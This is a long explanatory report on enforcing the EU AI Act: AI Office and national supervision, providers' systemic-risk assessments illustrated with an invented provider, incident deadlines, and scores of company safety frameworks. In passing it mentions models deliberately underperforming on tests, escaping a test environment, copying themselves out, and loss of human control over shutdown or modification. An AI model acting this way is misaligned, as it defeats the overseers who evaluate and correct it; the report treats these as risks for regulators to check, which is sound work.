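Customers could make up for this by monitoring the model themselves, but they do less of it when they are locked in. A hospital that cannot afford to switch to another model, for example, gains little from proving that its current one is faulty. Burnat and Davidson call the outcome "proxy compliance", meaning that the provider meets the visible requirement but mitigates less than would be best for society.

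Their worked example starts with a 60% risk of harm, a minimum auditability of 0.2 and no independent audits. When customers are heavily locked in, the provider's mitigation reduces the risk only to 37%. Making it much easier for customers to switch lowers the risk to 27%, and adding strong independent audits lowers it to zero. In this example, an audit strength of about 0.42 would be enough to eliminate the risk however locked in customers were.

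When the model is applied to the AI Act, documents the provider controls mainly affect t, while evaluations the regulator controls raise Δ. Burnat and Davidson conclude that audit rights are the strongest single remedy in the model. They warn that audits can also become a ritual if the auditor lacks real access or shares the company's interest in looking rigorous. They accept incident reports as a separate source of evidence, but only to the extent that the reports reach the regulator in usable form. The RubyGems case, in which OpenAI filed no formal report, illustrates the sort of gap they have in mind.

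The numbers are illustrative, and the same equations can also be used to argue for requiring documents. If the minimum auditability doubles to 0.4 while customers stay locked in and nobody carries out independent audits, the risk falls from 37% to about 25%, a larger reduction than easier switching achieves. But the benefit depends on how much the documents reveal. If α is a quarter as large, the risk starts at 47%, and doubling the minimum lowers it only to 44%.

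The model also leaves out fines for missing documents, which matter under Article 53. In the model, a provider pays a penalty only when harm has occurred and there is evidence of it, but under the Act the Commission can impose these fines without showing that anyone was harmed.

### How far reading can go

Officials can test some claims using only the provider's documents. If a file gives a model's parameters, training tokens and compute, they can check whether the three figures fit the usual approximation. This would catch an error like the one that probably affects the published figure for the smallest ESM3 model, but not a provider that had adjusted all three figures to keep a model below the threshold.

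That weakness prompted an open letter to EU leaders from three non-profit organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, they object that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including claims about compute and test results.

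The AI Office is currently short of staff. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The AI Office's small staff is another reason to begin with documents, since a letter takes far less work than a technical evaluation and officials can send the same questions to 30 companies. Christoph calls information requests the foundation of enforcement, because the AI Office cannot judge whether a provider meets its duties without reliable information about the model and its training. The Act sets the same order, allowing a compliance evaluation only when the information gathered is insufficient.

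The Commission can also hold a provider to its written answers. Suppose a provider says that its test environment has no route to the internet, and a model later escapes through one. The Commission can then pursue the provider for a false or incomplete statement, which may be much easier to prove than a failure to manage systemic risk. This gives providers a reason to check their test environments before they reply.

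This works best when the provider knows the truth and might be tempted to distort it, and is less useful for dangers the provider has not discovered.

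## Who supervises the products built on the models

Most people use a model inside a product, and the company that sells the product may have had no part in building the model. By default, national authorities supervise these products. The Digital Omnibus made a large exception in July 2026 by putting the AI Office in sole charge of systems that model makers build themselves and systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines.

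### From a complaint to a ban

Suppose that in 2028, when the high-risk rules apply, Lithuanian schools mark exams with software that a small company has built on someone else's model. A parent suspects that the software marks down pupils writing in their second language. Anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority. The European Commission's online guide *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* describes such complaints as essential to enforcement. The authority can also open a case on its own initiative, or after the provider reports a serious incident.

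Regulation 2019/1020 lets officials demand documents, inspect premises without warning and buy samples under a false name. For high-risk systems, the AI Act also gives them access to the provider's training and testing data. They can ask for the source code only if they need it to judge compliance and the documents, data and tests were not enough.

The law firm CMS, in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, considers even this limited access to code excessive in most cases, because the code may change continuously and most authorities would struggle to interpret it. The code might not help much anyway for a product built on a language model, since the relevant behaviour comes largely from the model's parameters. Officials would probably learn more by testing how the software marks a few thousand exam papers.

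Unfair marking may amount to discrimination, so the authority also has to work with the national bodies that protect fundamental rights. If the authority finds a breach, it must give the company at least ten working days to respond before ordering it to correct, withdraw or recall the software, unless the case is urgent.

If the company misses its deadline of at most 15 working days, the authority bans the software in Lithuania and notifies the Commission and the other member states. If nobody objects within three months, the ban counts as justified and the other countries must act against the software too. If another authority or the Commission objects, the Commission has six months from the notification to decide. If it upholds the ban, every member state has to follow, and if it rejects the ban, Lithuania has to lift it. For practices that the Act prohibits outright, the limits are 30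 days for objections and 60 days for the decision. Other countries can open their own cases without waiting for the Commission to decide.

Medical devices, toys and other products with their own EU safety laws usually stay with the authority that already inspects them. A provider can exempt a tool in a listed field, such as education, from the high-risk rules by documenting why it poses no significant risk, but the authority can overrule that assessment.

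### When a system complies and is still dangerous

The Act presumes that a high-risk system meets a requirement if it follows the harmonised standard for that requirement, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). But a standard covers only the dangers that its drafters thought of. For example, a tool that ranks emergency calls could pass every test in the standard and still give low priority to callers with a new kind of poisoning that the tests did not include.

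Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but still pose a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest. The provider has to remove the risk from every affected system on the EU market. The authority immediately informs the Commission, which decides whether the measure was justified and can propose a different one.

Article 82 is the closest that product law comes to systemic risk assessment, because officials do not have to prove a breach. It is still much narrower, since it applies to one system at a time and only to high-risk systems. It would not cover a general chatbot that was dangerous but not classed as high-risk. Authorities may also need it less often than one might expect. The Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to manage foreseeable risks, so an authority can usually treat a foreseeable danger as a breach.

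Article 82 applies to almost no systems for now, because the Omnibus postponed both the requirements for high-risk systems and the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The first systems will enter that category in December 2027.

### What the AI Office supervises alone

The original Act already gave the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over systems whose provider had also made the underlying model, as CMS notes. The European Union's Omnibus extended this to companies in the same corporate group, added online platforms, and spelled out that the Office is "exclusively competent". Under the amended Article 75, it alone supervises:

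- AI systems based on a general-purpose model, if the same provider or corporate group developed both the model and the system;
- AI systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine, which is a service that the Commission has designated under the Digital Services Act because it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU.

The first group has exceptions. National authorities still supervise AI systems related to products with their own EU safety laws, systems for critical infrastructure such as electricity supply, and systems for the administration of justice. They also supervise systems provided by police forces, border agencies and financial institutions, "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)".

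That last condition looks like a drafting mistake. Article 74(6) deals only with financial institutions, and the rule for the police and border agencies is in Article 74(8), so the exception, read literally, does not cover police forces. This will hardly matter unless a police force develops its own general-purpose model.

The Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group. A town hall that uses a model maker's chatbot therefore answers to its national authority for that use.

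### Four products and their supervisors

| Product | Who supervises the model | Who supervises the system | Who supervises the organisation using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model maker's own chatbot | AI Office | AI Office | National authority, if the user is an outside organisation |
| A bank's assistant built on another company's model | AI Office | National authority; normally the financial supervisor if the assistant is high-risk | The same national authority, since the bank is both provider and deployer |
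| A recruitment tool from a model maker | AI Office | AI Office | The employer's national authority |
| An AI feature inside a large social network | AI Office | AI Office | AI Office, if the network or its group provides the feature |

The AI Office is responsible for supervising ChatGPT on both grounds. OpenAI makes both the model and the chatbot, and *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. The second ground could matter because the exceptions apply only to the first. If OpenAI added a function to ChatGPT that counted as a medical device, the national device authority would supervise that function under the first ground, but the AI Office would supervise it under the second, read literally. The Omnibus's preamble says that national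 authorities should remain responsible where a sector has its own supervision, but it says this only about systems covered by the first ground.

Supervision of the bank's assistant stays with national authorities because the bank did not make the model. Which authority is responsible depends on what the assistant does. If it assesses whether customers can have a loan, it will be high-risk, and the financial supervisor will normally oversee it. If it only explains how to replace a lost card, it is not high-risk, and the country's general authority for AI will usually be responsible. According to *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026), banks welcomed the delay to the high-risk rules, but since August 2026 they have had to tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot.

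If the fault lies in the model, the national supervisor may need information about it that the bank does not have. Article 75 allows an authority investigating a high-risk system to ask the AI Office for help when it cannot get this information. The Office then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant.

Two authorities supervise the recruitment tool, even though one company made both the model and the tool. If the tool rejects too many older applicants, the cause might be the model, the way the provider built the tool, or a filter that the employer set. The AI Office can investigate the first two, but the authority in the employer's country is responsible for the third. Neither can finish the case without the other's findings.

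The platform ground applies to the social network regardless of whose model is behind the feature. Under the Omnibus, the platform's own risk assessment under the Digital Services Act is the first point of entry, though the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act. If an outside company provides the feature under its own name, the AI Office supervises that company, but a national authority supervises the network because it is then a deployer outside the provider's group.

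### The AI Office's powers over systems

The AI Office has all the powers of a national market surveillance authority over the systems it supervises, including the power in Article 82. The Omnibus adds detail and some limits to these powers. The Office can seek information by simple request or by binding decision, a choice it does not have for models under Article 91.

Officials can also inspect a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and seal its rooms. If the company obstructs them, the national authority must help, calling in the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but cannot demand the Office's case file or decide whether the inspection is necessary. Since many leading model makers do most of their engineering in the United States, inspections may matter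 less than the Office's powers to order a company to give it access to a system and explain how it works, and to order the company to preserve relevant data.

A company under investigation can offer commitments, and the Office can make them binding and close the case. It can reopen the case if the company breaks them, the facts change materially, or the decision was based on misleading information. If the case isn't closed this way, the Office sends the company its preliminary findings. If it still finds a breach, it adopts a decision, which may include a fine. It can also charge the company for the investigation.

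To make a company obey, the Office can impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. A company with a turnover of €100 billion a year takes in about €274 million a day, so its penalty could reach about €13.7 million a day.

The Office has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. According to Rijo's *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (2026), the Commission published a draft regulation in October 2026 under which six kinds of investigative step would each restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. The draft would let companies see the evidence against them only through outside advisers. The Commission planned to adopt it by the end of the year. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, broadly supports the draft in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office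 Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) but asks for stronger protection for third parties who give the Commission information.

### Four months to answer

A national authority that suspects a breach in one of these systems can no longer pursue the case itself under the AI Act. It can send the AI Office a reasoned request that names the company, describes the facts and identifies the rules at issue. The Office must take "utmost account" of the request and, within four months, either say that it will use its powers or explain why not.

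That is much longer than the 15 working days a company gets to correct a fault, and at the end of it the Office only has to say whether it will act. Article 75 gives the national authority no power to restrict the system in the meantime. Other laws may allow a restriction. The Omnibus leaves data protection law intact, for example, and Italy's data protection authority used that law to restrict ChatGPT in 2023, before the AI Act existed.

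Before banning, restricting, withdrawing or recalling a system in a country, the AI Office must in turn notify that country's authority.

### Approval before sale

Some high-risk systems must be assessed by an outside body before they go on the market. The Commission is responsible for this assessment when a system falls within the remit of the AI Office, which is legally the same thing as the Commission in Osborne Clarke's text of the Act. The Commission must give the work to notified bodies, which are independent organisations officially approved to assess products. The provider pays the notified body directly, and the Commission can take the work away from a body that does it badly.

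This role is limited mainly to biometric systems. Outside assessment is required for some of these, such as those that identify people by their faces, and for systems in products whose own safety laws already demand it. The exception for regulated products leaves most of the second group to national authorities. If a biometric system turns out to be dangerous after a notified body has passed it on the Commission's behalf, the AI Office will be in the awkward position of investigating a product that the Commission in effect let onto the market.

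### How ready the national authorities are

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. They also had to choose a single point of contact to deal with the AI Office and other countries. *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a European Parliament briefing (Marcelin, 2026), reports that by March 2026 the European Commission's list showed contact points for only eight of the 27 states. A copy of the list from April marked three of the eight, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, as still awaiting a final national decision.

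The Future of Life Institute published a fuller count on 17 June 2026. It looked at whether each state had named both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, the body that approves and monitors notified bodies:

| Status in June 2026 | Number | Member states |
|---|---|---|
| Both authorities named | 9 | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
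| One named, or plans announced | 12 | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
| Neither named | 6 | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

Of the EU's five most populous countries, only Italy had finished. Germany's bill still had to pass both houses of parliament.

A country may also name an authority without giving it all the required duties. The Future of Life Institute counts Denmark as complete because of a law that took effect in August 2025. But a year later the Danish newspaper B.T. reported that Denmark had still not named a national supervisor (*EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler*, 2026; in English, "EU rules for artificial intelligence apply but Danish complaint route is missing"). Both could be right if the 2025 law does not cover the duties that began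 in August 2026.

CMS gives a very different account. It reports about 2,000 market surveillance authorities across the EU and says every member state has notified its list. Most of these bodies already inspect other products. They include Greece's recycling agency and a regional inspectorate in Madeira. The figure shows how many bodies might one day have to interpret the AI Act, but gives little indication of how many are ready to do so.

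The gaps also affect the AI Office. Requests under Article 75 must go through the single point of contact, so a country without one has no proper way to ask the Office to act. The Office also depends on national authorities for help with inspections. The Commission can open an infringement procedure against a member state, which may end in court, but this will not produce trained inspectors quickly.

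### The postponed dates

The high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for systems in listed fields such as recruitment, education and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2027 for systems in regulated products such as medical devices. The Omnibus moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. The legislators' main reasons were that many countries had not set up their authorities and that the technical standards were late.

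The standards are still late. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Omnibus brought changes "more cosmetic than real" and only gave Brussels more time. Raposo's underlying complaint, that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, is a separate matter, but she has a point about the time, since the EU had only one standard with about 13 months left.

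The delay also leaves more products outside the rules. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. A company could launch a recruitment tool in November 2027 and keep selling the same version for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for use by public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

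Products built on general-purpose models may not keep the exemption for long, since providers often replace the underlying model. The Omnibus does not specify whether replacing the model counts as a significant change in design. If a replacement counts, most such tools will lose the exemption at their next major update. Otherwise, a tool could become far more capable and still be exempt as a product of 2027.

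National authorities have other rules to enforce in the meantime. Some prohibitions have applied since February 2025, and a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. Authorities can also enforce the duty to tell users when they are talking to a chatbot.

### Brussels or the capitals

The advantage of central supervision is clearest for a model maker's own chatbot. One company holds the documents for both the model and the product, and the same fault may appear in both. It would make little sense for 27 authorities to question OpenAI separately about a service that works in much the same way everywhere, and they might reach different conclusions. Schrepel (2026), who mapped national AI laws, argues in *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations* that enforcement now tests the EU's single market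 more than national rules do.

Local supervision also has good arguments behind it. CMS argues that a regulator can no longer supervise banking without supervising how banks use AI, so the authority that understands lending should also examine the software that makes lending decisions. The same goes for hospitals and power grids. Local officials are also more likely to speak the language of the people who complain, and to know how schools or employers in their country work. The exceptions in Article 75 largely reflect this reasoning.

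Another weakness of central supervision is that no one pursues a case if the AI Office declines it or is too busy. The Omnibus requires the Office to have adequate resources but leaves the amount to the EU's budget procedure. The Office was already stretched, and it has taken on a new set of products before many national authorities are ready to help it.

The division seems sensible for model makers' own products and for those in specialised sectors. It is harder to defend for products in between, where the supervisor depends on who owns the product. If a model maker and an independent start-up sell almost identical recruitment tools built on the same model, the AI Office supervises the first and a national authority the second. If the model maker then buys the start-up, the AI Office takes over supervision of the second tool, even though the tool itself has not changed.

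Ownership is also a poor guide to shared risk. In the earlier example of 1,000 deployers, 40 products from different companies relied on one model. The Omnibus would leave those products with national authorities unless they were part of a large platform. The AI Office would supervise the model, but national authorities would probably see the first signs of a common fault, one product at a time. How quickly they pass on their findings may matter more than which authority is in charge.

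## How providers must assess systemic risk

The AI Act requires the company that trained a model to assess systemic risk first, because that company knows far more about the model than a national authority, which sees only the products built on it. The AI Office then reviews the company's reasoning.

### What Article 55 requires

Article 55, which RGPD's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces, applies only to models in the upper tier. Their providers must:

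- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model, and the infrastructure that houses it, against attack.

The article does not define how much risk is too much and gives no deadlines in days. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) adds that the law does not specify which tests would produce meaningful evidence about the risks.

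The Code of Practice fills many of these gaps with ten commitments, available online in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The independent experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow them.

This example applies the commitments to an imaginary provider, Heron, which has a new model that is very good at writing software. Heron has to find out whether criminals could use the model for cyberattacks. The tiers, test results and estimates are also invented.

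### The framework

Heron first writes a safety and security framework, which explains how it will assess systemic risks and decide whether they are acceptable. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), AI companies began publishing such documents voluntarily in September 2023, and twelve had done so by December 2025.

Under the Code, a provider must approve its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. At least once a year after release, it must check whether the framework is still adequate and whether staff have followed it. It must record and explain every change to the framework.

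The core of the framework is a set of risk tiers. They must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The framework also describes the safeguards for each tier and estimates when the company will have a model that reaches the next one. Heron's tiers for cyber offence look like this:

| Invented tier | Test result that puts a model in the tier | Safeguards |
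|---|---|---|
| Cyber 1 | Solves half of a set of exercises that take a security student an hour | Terms of use that forbid attacks; basic monitoring |
| Cyber 2 | Takes over a small, badly maintained test network in at least 10% of attempts | Training to refuse attack requests; filters on inputs and outputs |
| Cyber 3 | Takes over a fully patched company network, without human help, in at least 10% of attempts | Full cyber abilities for vetted security firms only; strong protection against theft |
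| Cyber 4 | Takes over a copy of an electricity operator's network, while staff defend it, in at least 10% of attempts | No release |

### Which risks to assess

Every provider that follows the Code must assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, including making such weapons easier to obtain or more damaging;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
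- cyber offence, meaning large-scale and sophisticated attacks on computer systems;
- harmful manipulation, which distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The provider must also draw up its own list of other possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to public mental health, concentration of power and harm to animals. The provider must consider these, but it decides which of them are systemic. Heron might assess discrimination no further if it concludes that its model discriminates no more than much weaker models do, and that the risk is therefore not specific to high-impact capabilities.

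When enforcement began, the European Commission listed threats to fundamental rights alongside four other risks, which makes the duty to assess systemic risk sound broader than it is under the Code. The criticism that the Act's idea of systemic risk is too narrow therefore has some merit.

### From a scenario to a test

For each risk it has identified, the provider describes how the harm could come about. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a scenario from Meta's framework in which AI carries out every stage of an attack on a well-protected company network, for example to demand a ransom.

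In Heron's scenario, a criminal gang uses the model to hold hospitals to ransom. The gang has to find a way into their systems, take control of more machines, disable the backups and encrypt the data. If it can already buy good encryption tools, the model adds little to the last step. Finding a way in takes rarer skills, so Heron concentrates its tests on that step. It also gathers evidence that doesn't depend on its model, such as records of past attacks and interviews with security experts.

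The tests have to bring out at least as much of the model's ability as a real attacker could. Testers may need to give the model extra tools, computing time or training, and to test a version without its usual safeguards. They also have to guard against a model that recognises a test and deliberately does badly. The Code suggests that 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations.

Independent external evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one the provider has already assessed, or the provider has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, the provider must account for the extra uncertainty.

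Heron's model takes over the patched company network in 9 of 30 attempts, which puts it in Cyber 3. It fails all 20 attempts on the electricity network. But a model with a true success rate of 10%, enough for Cyber 4, would still fail 20 times in a row with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. That probability falls below 5% only after 29 straight failures.

The Code also requires a safety margin but does not specify its size. If Heron treats a 5% success rate as reaching Cyber 4, it needs 59 straight failures to show with 95% confidence that its model is below that rate. A careless provider could stop after 20 failures and truthfully report that its model had never succeeded.

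### Estimating probability and severity

Heron can learn from a test network what its model can do, but not how many criminals would use the model or how much damage they would cause. The provider has to estimate the probability and severity of the harm, either in figures or with a word such as "moderate".

Heron estimates the risk numerically. It assumes that 200 gangs a year would attempt an attack like the one in its scenario, each with a 1% chance of success without the model and 3% with it. The expected number of successful attacks therefore rises from 2 to 6 a year. If each causes €50 million of damage, the model adds €200 million of damage a year.

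If the Cyber 3 safeguards stop 90% of the gangs from getting useful help, 20 gangs have a 3% chance and 180 have a 1% chance, which gives 0.6 + 1.8 = 2.4 attacks. The model then adds only 0.4 attacks and €20 million of damage. If the safeguards stop only half the gangs, the model adds 2 attacks and €100 million of damage.

So the answer changes fivefold depending on a figure Heron cannot know before release, because criminals will keep looking for ways around the safeguards. The word "moderate" could describe either result.

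### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

Heron compares the remaining risk with the criteria in its framework, leaving a margin for tests that missed something, later improvements to the model and safeguards that fail. It decides that 0.4 extra attacks a year is acceptable, partly because security firms will use the same model to repair flaws before criminals find them. The Code requires Heron to justify this decision but does not determine whether it is right.

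If Heron had found the risk unacceptable, it would have had to hold the model back or restrict it, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The Code applies this rule to developing and using a model as well as selling it, so a company cannot avoid the rule by letting only its own staff use a dangerous model.

Heron can change its own tiers. If its next model reached Cyber 4, the framework would forbid the model's release. Heron could then add a Cyber 5 tier and move the ban there. It would have to explain the change and send the new framework to the AI Office, but it would not need permission.

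Providers can also justify a lighter assessment for a model that is no riskier than a "safe reference model". A model can qualify as the reference if it was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, the provider knows it well, and the provider has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A provider can therefore compare a new model with one that never went through the full process. This option probably matters most for smaller models, since the newest models are usually more capable than anything from early 2025.

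Heron's safeguards also depend on security, because a gang that stole the model could remove its filters. Under the Code, providers should name the attackers they are defending against. The Code defines an outside criminal threat as a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can download, since a thief would gain little.

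### The Model Report

Heron submits a Model Report to the AI Office explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change that judgment. The report includes all relevant test results, at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test, any available reports from outside evaluators, and plans for developing the model over the next six months.

Providers must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office believes the provider is acting in good faith, the provider can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it first submits an interim version with the main justification. Officials may therefore be reading about a model's dangers after the public has started using it.

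The provider must update the report if something seriously undermines its reasoning, such as a new ability, a serious incident or a near miss. For its most capable models, it must normally update the report every six months even if nothing like this happens.

| Step | What the provider decides | What the AI Office does |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Tiers, safeguards and the meaning of "acceptable" | Receives the full text and any changes |
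| Identifying risks | Which risks beyond the compulsory four are systemic | Can supply information that the provider must consider |
| Testing | Which tests to run and which outsiders to involve | Reviews the results and can request more samples |
| Estimating risk | The method, and whether to use figures or words | Reviews the estimate |
| Accepting the risk | Whether to proceed | Reviews the justification, but does not approve the release |
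| Mitigation | Which safeguards to use | Reviews them, and can test the model itself |

The AI Office can use its formal powers if it disagrees, but the provider makes the first decision at every step.

### When something goes wrong

The Code turns the duty to report serious incidents into deadlines, which run from the day the provider learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved:

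| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The provider then sends an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

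The deadline is longer for a death than for a computer breach, likely because a breach can spread within hours, while it may take longer to learn what part a chatbot played in a death. The two-day deadline will probably apply rarely, because most disruptions are reversible.

If a gang used Heron's model to break into a hospital, Heron would normally have five days to report it. But Heron could argue, as in the RubyGems case, that a break-in that harmed nobody was not a serious incident under the Act, whose definitions take priority over the Code's. The AI Office could answer that the Code sets a deadline for reporting such break-ins, which would make little sense if providers did not have to report them.

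### How well companies do this

Providers send full Model Reports to the AI Office but publish at most a summary, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. Outside researchers therefore study published frameworks, the safety documents that companies release with their models, and the models themselves. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that developers' transparency about their models fell in 2025 after improving the year before.

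Stelling and colleagues, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers did the scoring and two others checked it. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and the median was 18%. All twelve scored 10% or less on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them.

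The criteria resemble the Code's but set a deliberately ambitious standard, and they measure what companies promise in writing, which may be better or worse than what they do. Anthropic's score of 34% therefore does not mean that it is 34% compliant with the Code. The result for G42, an AI company that came third, deserves less weight because SaferAI had helped write its framework, as the study discloses.

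*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, an Oxford study, found relevant passages in the documents of at least five companies for most measures in a draft of the Code. This seems to suggest the opposite, but the study looked for precedents, and a statement that a company "may consider" pausing development counts as one. Stelling and colleagues gave such wording a low score because it commits the company to very little.

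The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers what companies do as well as what they promise. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, two months before enforcement began. Some of the experts campaign for stricter AI rules, which may incline them towards strict grades, but their criticisms are specific. No company had run "human uplift trials", which compare what people can do with and without a model, on the flagship models in the index. Without such trials, a figure like Heron's jump from 1% to 3% is mostly guesswork. The experts also found almost no truly independent review of companies' safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of its model had finished only after a period of broad internal use.

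Emmerson and colleagues tested 18 models directly instead of examining the documents. They used 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, sorted by the four risks that the Code requires providers to assess. They rewrote each item in four ways and also placed it in a realistic work scenario. Scores were 14 to 37 points lower when they counted only a model's worst answer to each item instead of averaging its answers.

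Part of that fall comes from requiring safe answers to all five versions. A model that answers each version safely 90% of the time, independently, would answer all five safely only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), a drop of 31 points even with no hidden weakness. The lower figure is still the relevant one for cyber offence, because a criminal can rephrase a request as often as necessary. In a human check, 83% of the rewritten items kept the original harm, so roughly one in six may have tested something else.

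The results for some of the best-known companies are:

| Company | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues | Safety frameworks, Future of Life Institute | Risk assessment, Future of Life Institute | Cyber offence score out of 100, Emmerson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− | C+ | 73.3 |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ | 67.9 |
| Meta | 21% | C− | D+ | 34.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C+ | 52.3 |
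| xAI | 16% | D | D− | 71.2 |
| Mistral | Not scored | F | F | 10.2 |

A higher cyber score means safer behaviour. xAI has the second-highest cyber score in the table despite a weak framework, so strong frameworks and safe model behaviour do not always occur together. Mistral had published no framework by the time of the index, but as a signatory to the Code, it may have given one to the AI Office privately.

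A safety score also leaves out how capable the model is. The dashboard that accompanies the tests lets users combine the two:

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Here s is the safety of the model's answers, c is its capability and w is the weight the user gives to capability. Suppose a capable, fairly careful model has s = 70 and c = 60, and a weak, careless one has s = 35 and c = 20. If capability counts for nothing (w = 0), the first scores higher, by 70 to 35. If only capability counts (w = 1), the second scores higher, by 80 to 40. With equal weights, both score 52.9. The right value of w can't be found by testing, just as Heron couldn't find out by testing how many attacks were acceptable.

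### Should companies grade themselves?

This process creates a conflict of interest, because the company that chooses the risk tiers, runs the tests and judges the results also profits if it finds the risk acceptable. Stelling and colleagues conclude that current frameworks are more useful for companies' own planning than for outside accountability. For example, xAI's draft framework contained specific thresholds, and its Grok 4 model exceeded the ones for cyber abilities. The final version of August 2025 left the thresholds out.

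Competition makes this worse. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous, and some now consider what competitors do. The Code makes no exception for competition. But since providers define "acceptable" themselves, a provider could argue that its model adds no risk because a rival already sells an equally dangerous one. If every provider reasoned that way, standards could fall without any of them openly abandoning those standards.

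One argument for self-assessment is that the company knows more about its model than the AI Office does. The company has the model, its training records and the engineers who built it, while the AI Office has few staff. Another is that fixed rules become outdated. The Code's chairs warned in 2025 that hundreds of models might exceed the Act's compute threshold within a few years, and they asked for regular reviews of the Code, for example every two years. Stelling and colleagues accept that loose wording may be practical while the science is unsettled.

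These are good reasons to let companies design the tests, but they do not explain the gaps in governance. The Code describes a senior executive who monitors risk and is not also responsible for building or selling the models. The companies' median score for having such an officer was 0%, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Other industries have had risk officers and auditors for decades, and new models do not make these roles obsolete.

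The argument that thresholds become outdated is also stronger for thresholds based on computing power, a rough proxy for danger, than for those based on harm itself. A threshold such as "can take over a hospital's network unaided" does not become outdated when twenty models pass it, because all twenty are dangerous.

Technical knowledge also doesn't qualify a company to decide how many extra attacks on hospitals society should tolerate. The AI Office could set that limit and leave the tests to the provider. If the limit were €50 million of added damage a year, Heron's model would pass if its safeguards stopped 90% of the gangs and fail if they stopped only half. The dispute would then be about how well the safeguards work, which outsiders can test.

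Such a limit would be hard to apply today. None of the twelve companies published probability or severity scores for its risk scenarios, and estimates for rare catastrophes would be much less reliable than Heron's. Asking for figures with ranges that reflect their uncertainty would be a reasonable start, but it would require changing the Code, which still allows qualitative ratings such as "moderate".

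## How the regulator tests models and receives warnings

Heron, the imaginary provider, could only estimate how well its safeguards would work, and its conclusion about the risk depended on that estimate. The AI Act allows the AI Office to test the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, so the Office does not have to rely on Heron's estimate.

### Two grounds for an evaluation

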